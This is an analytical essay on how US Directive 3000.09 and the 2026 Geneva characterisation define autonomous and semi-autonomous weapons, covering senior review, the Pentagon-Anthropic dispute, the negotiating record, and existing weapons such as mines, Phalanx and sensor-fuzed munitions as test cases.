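The two definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that its makers or users intend only for selected targets. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose unit only sends it against targets an operator has approved, fits the literal wording of both. The rules on senior approval settle this by counting a weapon as semi-autonomous if none of its modes is intended to be autonomous.

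### Missiles that lock on after launch

Some homing missiles lock on to a target before launch. Others fly to where the target should be, switch on their seeker, and home in on what it detects, without anyone confirming what that is. In its last minute, this second type acts much like a weapon that, once released, circles an area and dives on a match.

The directive nevertheless lists these missiles as semi-autonomous if their crews follow suitable procedures. The procedures must "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" are ones an operator selected. The acquisition basket is the region in which the seeker can find and lock on to something. The reasoning is that a person has chosen a target or a group of targets and the seeker will probably find nothing else, so whatever the missile hits is something a person chose.

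The first premise is that choosing a group amounts to choosing each target in it. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, and not a general class of target or a model of tank. Without this exclusion, an operator could "select" every enemy tank in a province, and the released weapon would count as semi-autonomous instead of autonomous.

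Within those limits the premise is reasonable. An operator who sends a missile at four warships has decided that any of the four may be sunk, so which one the missile hits matters little for the operator's responsibility. It matters more when the members of the group differ, as when an ambulance is travelling with tanks or one crew surrenders while the missile is in the air. Choosing the group counts as choosing each member only if the operator had grounds for attacking every one of them and those grounds still hold on impact.

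Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometres from where it started, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres, and any tank they met would look much like a member of the group. The operator would then have chosen a class of target within an area, which the directive excludes. Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group must be. One workable answer is that the selection lapses when the weapon can no longer distinguish members of the group from other objects of the same kind.

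The second premise is that the seeker will probably encounter nothing else, which depends heavily on flight time and shipping traffic. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to reach a warship that can sail at 30 knots. The ship may be anywhere within five nautical miles of its last known position, a circle of about 79 square nautical miles. If other vessels that could fool the seeker are scattered at random, one to every 500 square nautical miles, the chance that at least one is inside the circle is about 15 per cent. With a flight of twenty minutes, the circle is four times as large and the chance rises to about 47 per cent.

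Crews can improve these odds by getting closer, by waiting until the ship is alone, or by sending the missile a newer position in flight. But the directive's word "maximize" sets no minimum, so in a crowded strait the best available procedure may still leave a high chance that something else is in view. If the missile then hits a ferry, the strike counts under the directive as an unintended engagement, a risk that testing and design should reduce to acceptable levels, and the missile remains semi-autonomous. That seems right for a rare accident, but it is much less convincing when the crew knew beforehand that the seeker would quite likely have to choose between the warship and something else, because the operator's selection then does little to determine what the missile hits.

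The classification also depends on how people use the weapon. If a crew fires the same missile towards a stretch of sea where enemy ships might be, with no particular ship or group in mind, no operator has selected a target, so the missile is working as an autonomous weapon. The directive accounts for this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside its exempt roles without specific approval.

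Tan also gives the example of the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. If so, a weapon that could be autonomous is semi-autonomous in practice. The main advantage of a label based on use over the machine-based definitions is that it reflects what people decide. But an outsider cannot check the label by examining the drone, and a new order can quickly change it.

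The 2012 directive contained one safeguard against such a change. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapon would not select and attack new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 directive has no equivalent rule. However, a drone intended to select and attack new targets after losing communications would still have an autonomous mode and need review as an autonomous weapon.

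### Senior review and the incentive to avoid it

The directive prohibits no type of weapon, a point on which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects a number of news reports. It determines which weapons need senior approval on top of the ordinary process for acquiring them. Four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons without any intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only materiel and not people
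- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. A supervised weapon that searches for tanks to attack is not exempt, and neither is any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets.

The rest go through review twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that it keeps engagements within the intended time and area, that it takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research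 and engineering. The three officials then check that the tests were realistic, that training is adequate, that there is a system for monitoring changes, and that a demonstration has shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 waiver clause made an exception for the legal review, which could not be waived. The 2023 clause omits that exception, though a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text from the U.S. Congress, amends the federal code on the armed forces to require notice of these waivers.

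How often the review happens is hard to establish. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) reasoned that either no programme had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it for those that did. The outlet found later official statements more ambiguous. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators may know more than the public.

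These thresholds give designers a strong reason to keep weapons semi-autonomous. If a company makes a drone that can find and attack a tank on its own, adding a step in which an operator chooses the tank avoids two rounds of approval by some of the department's most senior officials. The military service buying the drone only has to document why the exemption applies. The service is also the first to judge whether it applies, because the working group that supports the reviewers advises on whether a weapon needs review only when asked.

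The policy's drafters would presumably want much of this, since the easiest way to avoid the review is to leave the choice of target to a person. But companies also benefit from including an approval step even if it is hurried, and from keeping the autonomous capability in the software while nobody declares an intention to use it. A commander who later wants that capability needs specific approval, but by then the drones are in stock, and an urgent waiver would be easy to justify in a war. Tan notes that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a company's own label is weak evidence of whether a weapon is autonomous.

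### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the setting. States used a similar phrase in the text they agreed in Geneva in 2026.

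The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that human judgement in this sense requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander exercises this judgement by studying an area, concluding that an autonomous weapon would be lawful and suitable there, and launching it, even though nobody approves the strike that follows.

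Pentagon officials nevertheless describe the directive as if it required more. One told NOTUS in June 2026 (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such phrase, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists the human-in-the-loop requirement among the myths about American policy. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, but that is also true of a weapon that finds its own target after release.

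The standard still sets practical requirements. The controls must show operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, give feedback on its status, and let them switch functions on and off. Operators need training in the system's limitations, including how an adversary might exploit them. A reviewer could cite these requirements to reject a weapon that searches without any boundary or that its crew does not understand. But reviewers have no measure of how much judgement is enough, so two panels could reach different conclusions about the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

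In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The directive requires weapons within its scope to be consistent with the responsible AI strategy and to have some monitoring after fielding. But some of the ten projects were surveillance or decision-making tools, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that anyone breached the directive.

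### Doctrine, memorandum and the missing update

The targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 has a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV, which also quotes the passage on AI initiating actions while people monitor it, the chapter predicts that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

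Doctrine guides commanders and their staffs in choosing targets but does not amend the directive. If AI initiated an attack while an operator watched, the system would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would need both rounds of senior approval unless a defensive exemption applied. The directive therefore already permits the weapons that the doctrine anticipates, though they are slow to field.

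On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review of it every year. The update was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not order changes to the definitions or the list of exemptions, but it calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some officials may see the double senior review as one. It also calls for AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervised weapon that attacks without approval could meet that definition.

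A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of rushing the revision. Gallego (2026) feared that weaker testing would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that adversaries might provoke such incidents by tampering with hastily fielded weapons, hoping that host countries would then restrict American bases. Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law.

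The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and three months later there was no public sign of a new directive. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a 30 November memo setting a timetable for a new headquarters for uncrewed forces, but did not mention a revised directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the April doctrine. By law it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and the contents of any update are unknown.

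Congress was also considering new rules that summer. A Senate defence bill would have put some of the directive's testing requirements into law and barred the military from planning attacks with AI unless it incorporated "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill did not define the phrase. The House version would have required the Pentagon to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The article judged the prospects of the new rules uncertain.

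Tan's proposals for the update are modest. The directive would describe target groups more clearly and keep pace with what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out sequences of actions instead of only analysing information. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* took a similar position before the 2023 revision. It saw no need for a broad rewrite but pointed to undefined new terms.

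The directive fits agentic systems poorly because it covers only weapon systems, and targets may increasingly be chosen elsewhere. For example, software on a headquarters server might choose a vehicle and send its coordinates to an ordinary guided missile. The missile itself would seem no more autonomous than any other, since it only goes where something directs it. But the directive defines an operator as a person, and no person selected the vehicle, so on a strict reading the missile is not being used semi-autonomously. Still, it is doubtful that anyone would send it for senior review, because the server might not count as part of a weapon system. An update could close this gap by applying the test to the whole chain from detection to strike.

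### The dispute over "fully autonomous weapons"

These ambiguities had already become a public issue in February 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon had asked AI companies to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

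On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts in March. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April a federal appeals court refused Anthropic's request for a stay, and according to the Congressional Research Service, this refusal undid the injunction.

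The directive has no "fully autonomous" category. The Congressional Research Service equates the term with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon but contrasts it with supervised weapons, which the directive treats as a kind of autonomous weapon. Anthropic's refusal could therefore cover either only weapons that nobody supervises or every weapon that can attack without a person's approval. The Bloomberg report supports the broader reading, since it describes Anthropic as insisting that humans should make the final decision to use force. On that reading, the refusal would also cover using Claude in the supervised defensive weapons that the directive exempts from senior review.

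The Pentagon's phrase, "all lawful purposes", was just as broad. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so the phrase could include them once they had passed any required review. Assuring Anthropic that the department follows its own directive would not have met the company's objection, because the directive allows human judgement to end at launch.

Clearer wording would have narrowed the dispute but not ended it, because the two sides also disagreed about surveillance, the reliability of the models, and whether a supplier may restrict what a government does with its product. The June memorandum addressed the last question by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that the military depends on. The dispute was not about a particular weapon, and in April there was no public indication that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model inside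 an autonomous weapon.

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, refers to Directive 3000.09. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that the directive prohibits neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons and only requires that both allow appropriate human judgement. This reference therefore restricts weapons less than the limit Anthropic wanted. If it also covers later versions of the directive, the Pentagon could loosen the restriction further by revising its own policy.

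## The characterisation agreed in Geneva in 2026

The American directive binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it. In September 2026, governments that disagree about most of this subject, including the United States, Russia and China, accepted a common description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The description is paragraph 25 of the final report of the Group of Governmental Experts. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said it had met formally for 30 days over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held the following week.

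Paragraph 25 identifies the weapons that the rest of the report deals with, but it doesn't ban anything. The chair called it a "working characterization", and Pakistan's delegate stressed that this is less than a definition and need not be watertight.

### From the December draft to the final paragraph

Delegations argued over the wording until the last day. On 31 August they went through a draft on a screen. On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report but asked everyone to leave paragraph 25 alone, because "we are still doing some thinking on that", as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted the report, the chair read out for the record the group's understanding of paragraph 25.

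The UN's transcripts of these meetings are unofficial and machine-generated, so they are more reliable for the arguments than for the exact wording. The authoritative wording is in the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

The table compares the 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) with the paragraph as it stood in its last week. The right-hand column follows the 31 August draft, except for "is capable of", which the chair quoted on 4 September.

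| Part of the paragraph | December 2025 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes up a system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" |
| What it does | It "can" identify, select and engage a target | It "is capable of" doing so |
| Whose intervention is absent | A human operator's, "in the execution of these tasks" | That of "a human operating the system" |
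| A: target profiles | A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters | A system still counts if a human determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" |
| A: targets that people choose | No provision | A system does not count when the attackers determine the specific target or "specific group of targets" |
| B: use that kills nobody | A system still counts | A system still counts |
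| C: later changes | States may exclude types of system | States may exclude or include types of system |

The largest change is the exclusion for targets that people choose, which led Norway to call the new version "a marked step back". The smaller changes also have consequences.

The word "integrated" determines how much equipment counts as one weapon. According to the United Nations' transcript of 31 August, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia wanted the paragraph to cover systems whose attack, targeting and command elements are in separate units. France also thought the components need not be in one place. Israel objected that weapons routinely draw on large amounts of outside information, and that loose wording could make a data source count as part of the weapon. It preferred the term "integral". The United States suggested components "whose integrated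 functions enable the system" to identify, select and engage, so that the system as a whole has to perform these functions. Israel said it could consider this wording.

This affects the earlier case, in which software on a headquarters server chooses a target for an ordinary guided missile. Under the Russian and French reading, the server and the missile can together form a lethal autonomous weapon system, although neither is one alone. Under Israel's reading, the server might be an outside source of information, which would make the missile the whole weapon. The broader reading is better, because otherwise a designer could take a weapon out of scope by moving its targeting software to another building.

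The change to the wording about human involvement seems less helpful. In the December text, the human was absent from "the execution of these tasks", which clearly meant identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Suppose a pilot steers an armed drone by remote control while its software finds and attacks targets. The December wording covers this drone because the pilot doesn't intervene in any of the listed tasks. Under the later wording, a government could argue that the drone isn't covered because someone is operating it. That argument should fail, since steering is still not an intervention in targeting, but the December wording ruled it out.

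### Two meanings of "identify"

The group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, Sari writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Norway told the other delegations that it had made a big concession on this point. Identification was once an alternative to the other functions, but now a weapon has to identify, select and engage to be covered by the characterisation.

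The word in paragraph 25 could refer to either of two stages. People draw up the target profile and set how close a match it requires before launch, and the weapon does the matching afterwards. A background paper that the chair issued in 2025 separates identification before activation from identification after it, but paragraph 25 does not make this distinction.

If "identify" meant drawing up the target profile, hardly any existing weapon would qualify, because people do that. Sari's example is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. In its automatic target recognition mode, it learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and then matches what its camera sees against them. Its users also set the policy on whether it may attack a secondary target. Someone determined to exclude the bomb from the characterisation could say that humans had identified its targets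 in advance.

Subparagraph A rules out that argument, since a system still meets the characterisation when a human has determined the potential targets or their characteristics. "Identify" must therefore refer to the matching after activation. China proposed deleting this sentence because it found it vague and liable to cover missiles. The chair warned that removing any element of subparagraph A "would really tear apart the text".

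Sari had recommended dropping "identify" and treating identification as part of selection. One reason is that, with three functions listed, a token human contribution to any one of them might take the weapon out of scope. For example, a soldier could confirm that the shape on a screen is a vehicle while software decides whether to attack it. The group kept "identify". Whether such a token role would take a weapon out of scope will depend on how states read "without intervention". Under a sensible reading, the test would be whether the person's contribution settled which object the weapon struck.

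South Africa wanted to add the word "positively", so that the characterisation would cover only weapons that can "positively identify" a target. It hoped this would bring some certainty and help with accountability. Norway sympathised but pointed out that the addition would exempt the weapons that are worst at telling targets apart. Good identification should instead be a requirement for weapons already in scope.

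### "Lethal" and "is capable of"

The group's mandate includes the word "lethal", so the delegations could not simply drop it. Austria noted that "lethal" is not a category in humanitarian law, and for the same reason France thought the group should not define it. The word can describe a weapon that is able to kill or an attack that has killed someone.

In September 2025 the chair proposed a definition in which "lethal" referred to "the capacity to cause death to a person", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The December text omitted that sentence and kept only the point that became subparagraph B, that a system remains covered even if its users damage objects or injure people without killing anyone.

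Russia still objected at the final session and asked for the words "causing death to a person" in the opening sentence, arguing that the paragraph would otherwise cover attacks on infrastructure and exceed the mandate. Norway replied that nobody could then classify a weapon until after it had fired. The characterisation would therefore be useless to anyone reviewing a weapon before buying it. The same type of drone would fall outside it after destroying an unmanned radar, but within it after hitting a radar with its crew inside.

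The United States, India and Israel proposed a milder phrase, "with lethal force", which describes the kind of force a weapon uses and doesn't require a death. Switzerland feared that even this would create new boundaries to argue about.

States also disagreed about whether the paragraph should refer to a system's design. China wanted it to describe systems designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Israel wanted "designed to" in place of "can", because design reflects a weapon's intended use and the convention's protocols already use such language. India supported the change but did not treat it as a red line. It added that "designed to" is a different test from "primarily designed to", the wording in the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons that has led to disagreements.

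Norway replied that design intent is hard to prove, and that most weapons are built to cause a physical effect that users can put to different purposes. A test of whether the designers meant to kill people would therefore cover little except anti-personnel weapons. Switzerland said that such a test would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that the group had considered but not adopted wording about a system's purpose or primary function. The chair also said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, "including the manner of engagement". This makes most sense if the characterisation's final sentence describes how the weapon engages, perhaps with the "lethal force" that several delegations had asked for. Either way, as far as a chair's statement can settle the matter,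 a weapon that can kill is covered even when its users send it against an empty building.

A capability test is harder to evade than one based on intentions. Dormant software for choosing targets would be enough to satisfy the opening sentence agreed in Geneva, even though it doesn't trigger senior review in the Pentagon if nobody intends to use it. But capability can be difficult to establish from outside and may change with an update. Lundgren and Wood's objection about weapons with broken software also applies to "capable of".

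### Groups of targets that people have chosen

The characterisation excludes even a fully capable weapon when the people "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Brazil understood this exclusion as leaving out fire-and-forget weapons, which armed forces have long had. Italy welcomed it because it confined the paragraph to cases where no human determines the object of the attack.

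The word "group" caused the most difficulty. The chair's drafting suggestion in March mentioned only "the specific target or targets". By the summer the wording also covered groups, which Pakistan considered dangerous. Soldiers usually describe a group by its characteristics. If describing a group were enough to count as a person choosing it, the exclusion would cover weapons released to hunt a whole category of targets, and the rule about human-made target profiles would have almost no effect. Pakistan pointed out that the talks exist because of such weapons.

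On 31 August the chair's draft used the phrase "specific group of targets". The ICRC wanted "group of specific targets" instead, so that each object in the group would have to be specific. Austria, Switzerland and Norway also preferred this wording. Russia had already said it could not accept it. The chair had also rejected it, arguing that it would treat the members of the group as individual targets and make the word "group" superfluous.

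The final text kept the chair's wording, but the understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September gave the ICRC and Pakistan much of what they wanted. Under that understanding, a specific group is one that the attackers "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation that they identified. A category or class "within which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage" is not a specific group, and the characterisation still covers a weapon sent against one.

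Suppose a reconnaissance drone films six enemy howitzers parked in a quarry. An officer studies the footage, decides that all six are lawful targets, and sends three loitering munitions that may each hit any of them. Software chooses which howitzer each munition hits, but the officer has determined the group of targets, so the characterisation does not cover this attack.

Now suppose the officer knows only that enemy howitzers are somewhere in a valley. The officer loads the same profile into the same munitions and sends them to search the valley and attack any howitzer they find. This attack falls within the characterisation because nobody has determined a particular group of howitzers to attack. The officer has chosen a category and an area, and the munitions identify which objects in the valley belong to the category.

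The cases differ in whether the attackers had particular objects in mind before the weapon chose among them. Making the search area smaller doesn't change which case applies. If the officer had never seen the quarry and ordered the munitions to hit any howitzer inside it, the munitions would still be searching for members of a class, though with fewer chances to go wrong.

This also means that the same munition can be inside the characterisation in one attack and outside it in the next, although the chair insisted that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". The opening sentence is about capability, but the exclusion depends on how the weapon is used. This causes little difficulty for rules about attacks, but it complicates legal reviews, which take place before anyone has planned an attack. The most workable approach would be to review every weapon that has the capability and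 apply the exclusion only to particular attacks, although the chair's statement doesn't make this explicit.

The American phrase "specific target groups" sets almost the same limit, since it also rules out general classes. But the directive refers to selection by an operator, while the Geneva exclusion also applies when the people who planned or ordered the attack made the choice, even if whoever launches the weapon had no part in it. The directive also requires crews to maximise the probability that a seeker finds only selected targets, and the chair's explanation contains no such rule.

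The characterisation also sets no time limit. Brazil warned that a munition sent against a specific target might circle for hours or days, until the circumstances its operators knew about had changed. It argued that the problems are then effectively the same as those of autonomy. Brazil proposed that a weapon should be excluded only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland backed the proposal, and Norway found it promising. Another United Nations transcript shows that Nigeria, an observer, also backed it.

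In the closing account, the chair mentions only the choice of target. If the officer's munitions circle the quarry for three hours while the howitzers leave and a civilian recovery vehicle arrives, the strike could still count as an attack on a group that people had chosen. Brazil was right that the exclusion should take such changes into account.

### Broad scope, narrow scope and what coverage means

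The ICRC wanted a characterisation that captures every system of concern. In a paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) urged states not to reduce the scope of paragraph 25, which it called "workable and principled" and the foundation for all the provisions after it. Austria, Sri Lanka, Peru and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also opposed narrowing the paragraph.

Norway, which gave the fullest argument, wanted the characterisation to cover weapons that automatically identify, select and engage even when an operator has chosen the target, because a long running time or a wide search area can weaken human judgement in those cases too. It also saw no harm in covering close-in defences and fire-and-forget munitions, since later rules would require little of such weapons if they raised no particular concern about human control. Norway accepted the exclusion to reach agreement,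 but warned that "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change". Negotiators can add exceptions to a broad text later more easily than they can widen a narrow one.

On the other side, China argued that the convention's work on emerging technologies should not extend to long-existing weapons that international law already regulates. It feared that too narrow a scope would leave loopholes and too wide a scope would obstruct future technology. India also wanted a middle course. It was particularly worried about the word "components", since most of them have civilian uses and it did not want weapons rules to hamper peaceful research. Israel's and Russia's proposals would each have removed some systems from the paragraph, and the United States wanted lethality in the opening sentence.

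Several delegations replied to such worries that covered systems would not necessarily be banned. France said the characterisation identifies which systems a future instrument would apply to, without judging what it should require of them. Chile and Pakistan made the same point. The report's structure supports this view, because it prohibits some covered systems and sets conditions on the use of others.

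The reply is correct but incomplete. A government whose missile falls within paragraph 25 may keep it, but can expect questions about the missile's legal review, testing and limits on use, and a later treaty could make its answers binding. States that own such missiles therefore have reason to care about the boundary even if nobody proposes a ban. As France noted, humanitarian law still governs weapons that paragraph 25 leaves out.

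Türkiye took the most guarded position on the final day. It read paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, which is close to what subparagraph C provides. It had earlier insisted that the group preserve "in full" the exclusion for targets chosen by people. Türkiye said that the report creates no new legal obligations, and that references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. It held that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters authorised by a human. It opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

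The self-protection part of this reading needs attention, because a drone that defends itself by firing at whatever threatens it is selecting and engaging a target. Türkiye was commenting on a later paragraph about changes to mission parameters, so its remark does not exclude such a drone from paragraph 25. But the remark suggests that Türkiye would consider a general authorisation before the mission sufficient.

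Lundgren and Wood make the opposite complaint to the ICRC's, that broad definitions of this kind cover too much. The Geneva wording does not cover their combat dog, which is not a combination of weapons and technological components, or their chatbot, which contains no weapon in the convention's sense. It deals less well with the older weapons they mention. The exclusion helps with an anti-radiation missile whose crew has chosen a particular radar, but not with a ship's gun in automatic mode, whose crew cannot choose an incoming missile that nobody has fired yet. So the complaint has some force, although for Norway this breadth was harmless.

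### The Review Conference and the new mandate

Paragraph 25 emerged from the final week more intact than much of the report. Human Rights Watch criticised deletions elsewhere that it attributed to states including Russia and the United States, but still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. That was a majority of the 128 parties counted by the chair, but decisions under the convention require consensus.

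Support was wider in the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a vote. In October 2026 its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of the year.

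The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Most countries favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to a Swiss broadcaster's report cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

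The group of experts now has two years to elaborate an instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

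The difference between "develop" and "negotiate" may be small, since a group that drafts an instrument line by line is negotiating it, even under a mandate to "develop" it. Leaving the legal form open could matter more. States that expect a political declaration can accept a broad paragraph 25 with little risk, but those that fear a treaty have reason to dispute every weapon it might cover. Subparagraph C allows states to reopen the paragraph to broaden or narrow it. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference expects the next two years to clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can only be regulated. Any party to the convention can block a change to the exclusion, including the time limit that Brazil wanted.

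## Mines, homing missiles and close-in defences as test cases

Armed forces already own many of the weapons that the Geneva group will have to classify over the next two years. Eight of them, from a buried mine to a radar-guided gun, are good tests for the definitions because engineers understand them well and most are of types that have been in service for decades. For each, it helps to know what the operator decides, what is left to the sensor, and how long and over how wide an area the weapon acts without further human input.

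### Weapons that wait for a target

The soldier who buries an anti-personnel pressure mine chooses the place and arms the fuse, but does not choose the victim. The mine explodes when anyone puts enough weight on its spring-loaded plate, and a small child's weight is often enough. It can harm only people within range of its blast and fragments, but it can stay live for decades.

An encapsulated torpedo mine applies the same idea under water with a much better sensor. The US Navy's Mk 60 CAPTOR, now out of service, was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. People chose where to lay it and loaded the acoustic signatures of submarines. When a sound matched, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed in by itself. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of officials and independent experts, records that nobody can communicate with such mines once they are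 laid. Some shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active until the battery runs out. A crew therefore cannot correct a signature or call off an attack, but it has more control than the soldier with the pressure mine over what kind of object sets off the weapon.

Like a mine, a close-in defence gun waits for a target, but its crew stays with it. On a ship with a Phalanx, the crew decides when to switch on automatic mode. The gun's radar and computer then use an approaching object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat, and the gun fires if it is. Its range is only a mile or two, and each engagement lasts seconds, though automatic mode may stay on for hours.

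The land-based version, C-RAM, defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its operators continually enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the computer uses to work out where the gun may fire. Bullets that miss self-destruct in the air. The commander decides when to activate the system and can switch it off at any time. People don't choose the individual rockets or shells it shoots at, but they do a lot to determine what else could be in the line of fire.

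### Weapons that search at the end of a flight

A fighter pilot with a heat-seeking missile usually picks the target before firing. The pilot points the missile's seeker at an enemy aircraft, waits for the tone that signals a lock on its heat, and fires. For some seconds, the seeker then steers the missile towards the aircraft the pilot chose, sensing a narrow cone of sky. A flare or another hot engine can still draw the missile away. Some recent missiles can also lock on after launch, which again raises the problem that the seeker might find something other than the intended target.

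The sensor does more in a sensor-fuzed munition, where the gun crew chooses the area and time of the attack and the sensor selects the vehicle to hit. The crew fires an artillery shell, such as the Swedish-French BONUS, at a place where someone has reported armoured vehicles. The shell opens overhead and releases two submunitions. Each spins as it falls, scanning the ground, and fires a slug of metal at an object that matches its profile of a vehicle. However, the search covers only a few hectares and ends within seconds, so a civilian lorry has little time to drive into the area.

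The British Brimstone, a missile that aircraft fire at vehicles, can either search for a target itself or attack one that a person has chosen. In its original form, the crew defines an area on the ground, and the missile's radar searches there for something that looks like an armoured vehicle. The crew can set a much larger search area than a BONUS shell's, but the flight is still short. A later, more advanced version adds a laser seeker, so that someone can mark a particular vehicle with a laser beam for the missile to attack.

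Torpedoes differ in the same way. The 2016 report describes the Sea Hake, which has its own sonar but trails a cable through which an operator can redirect it. The MU90 has no cable and finds its target submarine without an operator's help, though its makers programmed it not to operate above a certain depth. That crude limit should keep it away from most surface ships, however well its software recognises targets.

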